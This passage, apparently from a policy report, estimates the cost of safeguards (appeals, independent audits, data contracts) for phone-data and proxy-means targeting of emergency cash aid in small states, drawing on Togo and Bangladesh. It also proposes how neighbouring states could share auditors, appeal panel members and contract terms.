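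The estimates assume that a third of refused households call the phone line for five minutes each, and that a fifth of refused households appeal, with each case taking 20 minutes. The survey covers about 490 households, enough to measure the exclusion error rate to within 10 percentage points. An audit office or a university should run it, because the ministry has an interest in the result.

Together these safeguards would cost between $17,000 and $37,000, or 2 to 4% of the budget. The government also has to set aside money for people who win their appeals. If it made mistakes as often as Togo's phone model, about 620 of the 2,800 appeals should succeed, and paying those applicants would take around $90,000. That money is aid rather than an administrative cost, since it goes to families who should have been paid in the first place.

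The cost of the safeguards depends mainly on how many people the programme refuses, not on its budget. If the same 20,000 households applied for a share of $100,000, protecting them properly could take more than a third of the money. A programme that small should avoid ranking people. It could, for example, pay every household in the few worst-hit villages and use the appeals officials only to settle who lived there.

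In a small state, the official hearing an appeal may already know that the applicant's boat sank, so a case can take minutes. But the official may also be the applicant's cousin, so at least two people should decide each appeal, and anyone related to the applicant should step aside. Their written reasons can be a single sentence, as long as someone else can check it.

A model that uses phone data needs extra protections, and the government has to write them into its contracts before it pays any money. The contracts should give the ministry a working copy of the model, each applicant's score and quick checks of disputed records, and should require the phone operator to delete the extracted data by a fixed date. The ministry should also have a simple rule ready to use if the model does worse than it in tests before launch. Hiring a lawyer for two weeks and an analyst for a month might cost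 $10,000. Togo's researchers signed data agreements with the operators, and Bangladesh's operators ran the feature-extraction program themselves, but there is no public evidence that either government could recompute a disputed score. A ministry that can't name the official who will recompute disputed scores should not use a model to refuse people aid.

### What neighbouring states can share

Small states could share the people and documents they need only occasionally. Related kinds of sharing already exist, but no known regional body audits algorithmic targeting or hears appeals against it, so the proposals here are recommendations.

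The eight members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union use a shared design for their surveys of household living conditions. About 60 statisticians from these countries discussed the survey's third edition in Lomé in March 2026, according to Togo First's *Togo commits to completing household living conditions survey by end-2026* (2026). Each country still has to interview its own households, but it doesn't have to design the questions or methods alone. Togo's 2018–2019 round supplied the data for Novissi's proxy means test. In a state of 20,000 households, reusing a recent survey would cut the cost of a proxy means test from $3.90 to about $1.57 per household.

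Auditors would be fairly easy to share. If eight small states each needed four interviewers for a month, one team of four could do all the work in eight months and improve with practice. Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu have already pooled auditors to examine public accounts. The main difficulty is that a cyclone can hit several of these states at once, and they would all need the team at the same time. An audit can wait a few months, but families' memories of the period before payment will fade. Local interviewers would also have to translate, and the visiting auditors would need a legal right to see the records.

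Appeals over emergency aid must be decided quickly. They also depend on local evidence, such as whether a roof collapsed or who lives in a house, so a distant panel would be slower and often less well informed, though its members would be less likely to know the applicant. As a compromise, local officials could collect the evidence and decide ordinary cases, with a panel member from another state joining by phone when everyone nearby has a conflict of interest. The Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court, which serves six independent states and three British territories, is a precedent for sharing judges. National law would have to give the outside member the power to change a decision, because otherwise the ministry could ignore that member's ruling.

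Contract terms are the cheapest thing for governments to share. One lawyer could draft terms on disputed records, privacy and access to the model for a whole region, and each government could adapt them to its own law. The same few phone companies operate on many Caribbean and Pacific islands, so governments could also negotiate with them jointly. A company might ignore a request from a state of 70,000 people, but it has more reason to listen to ten governments that license its networks. The governments should settle the terms before the storm season, while they still have time to reject a bad offer.
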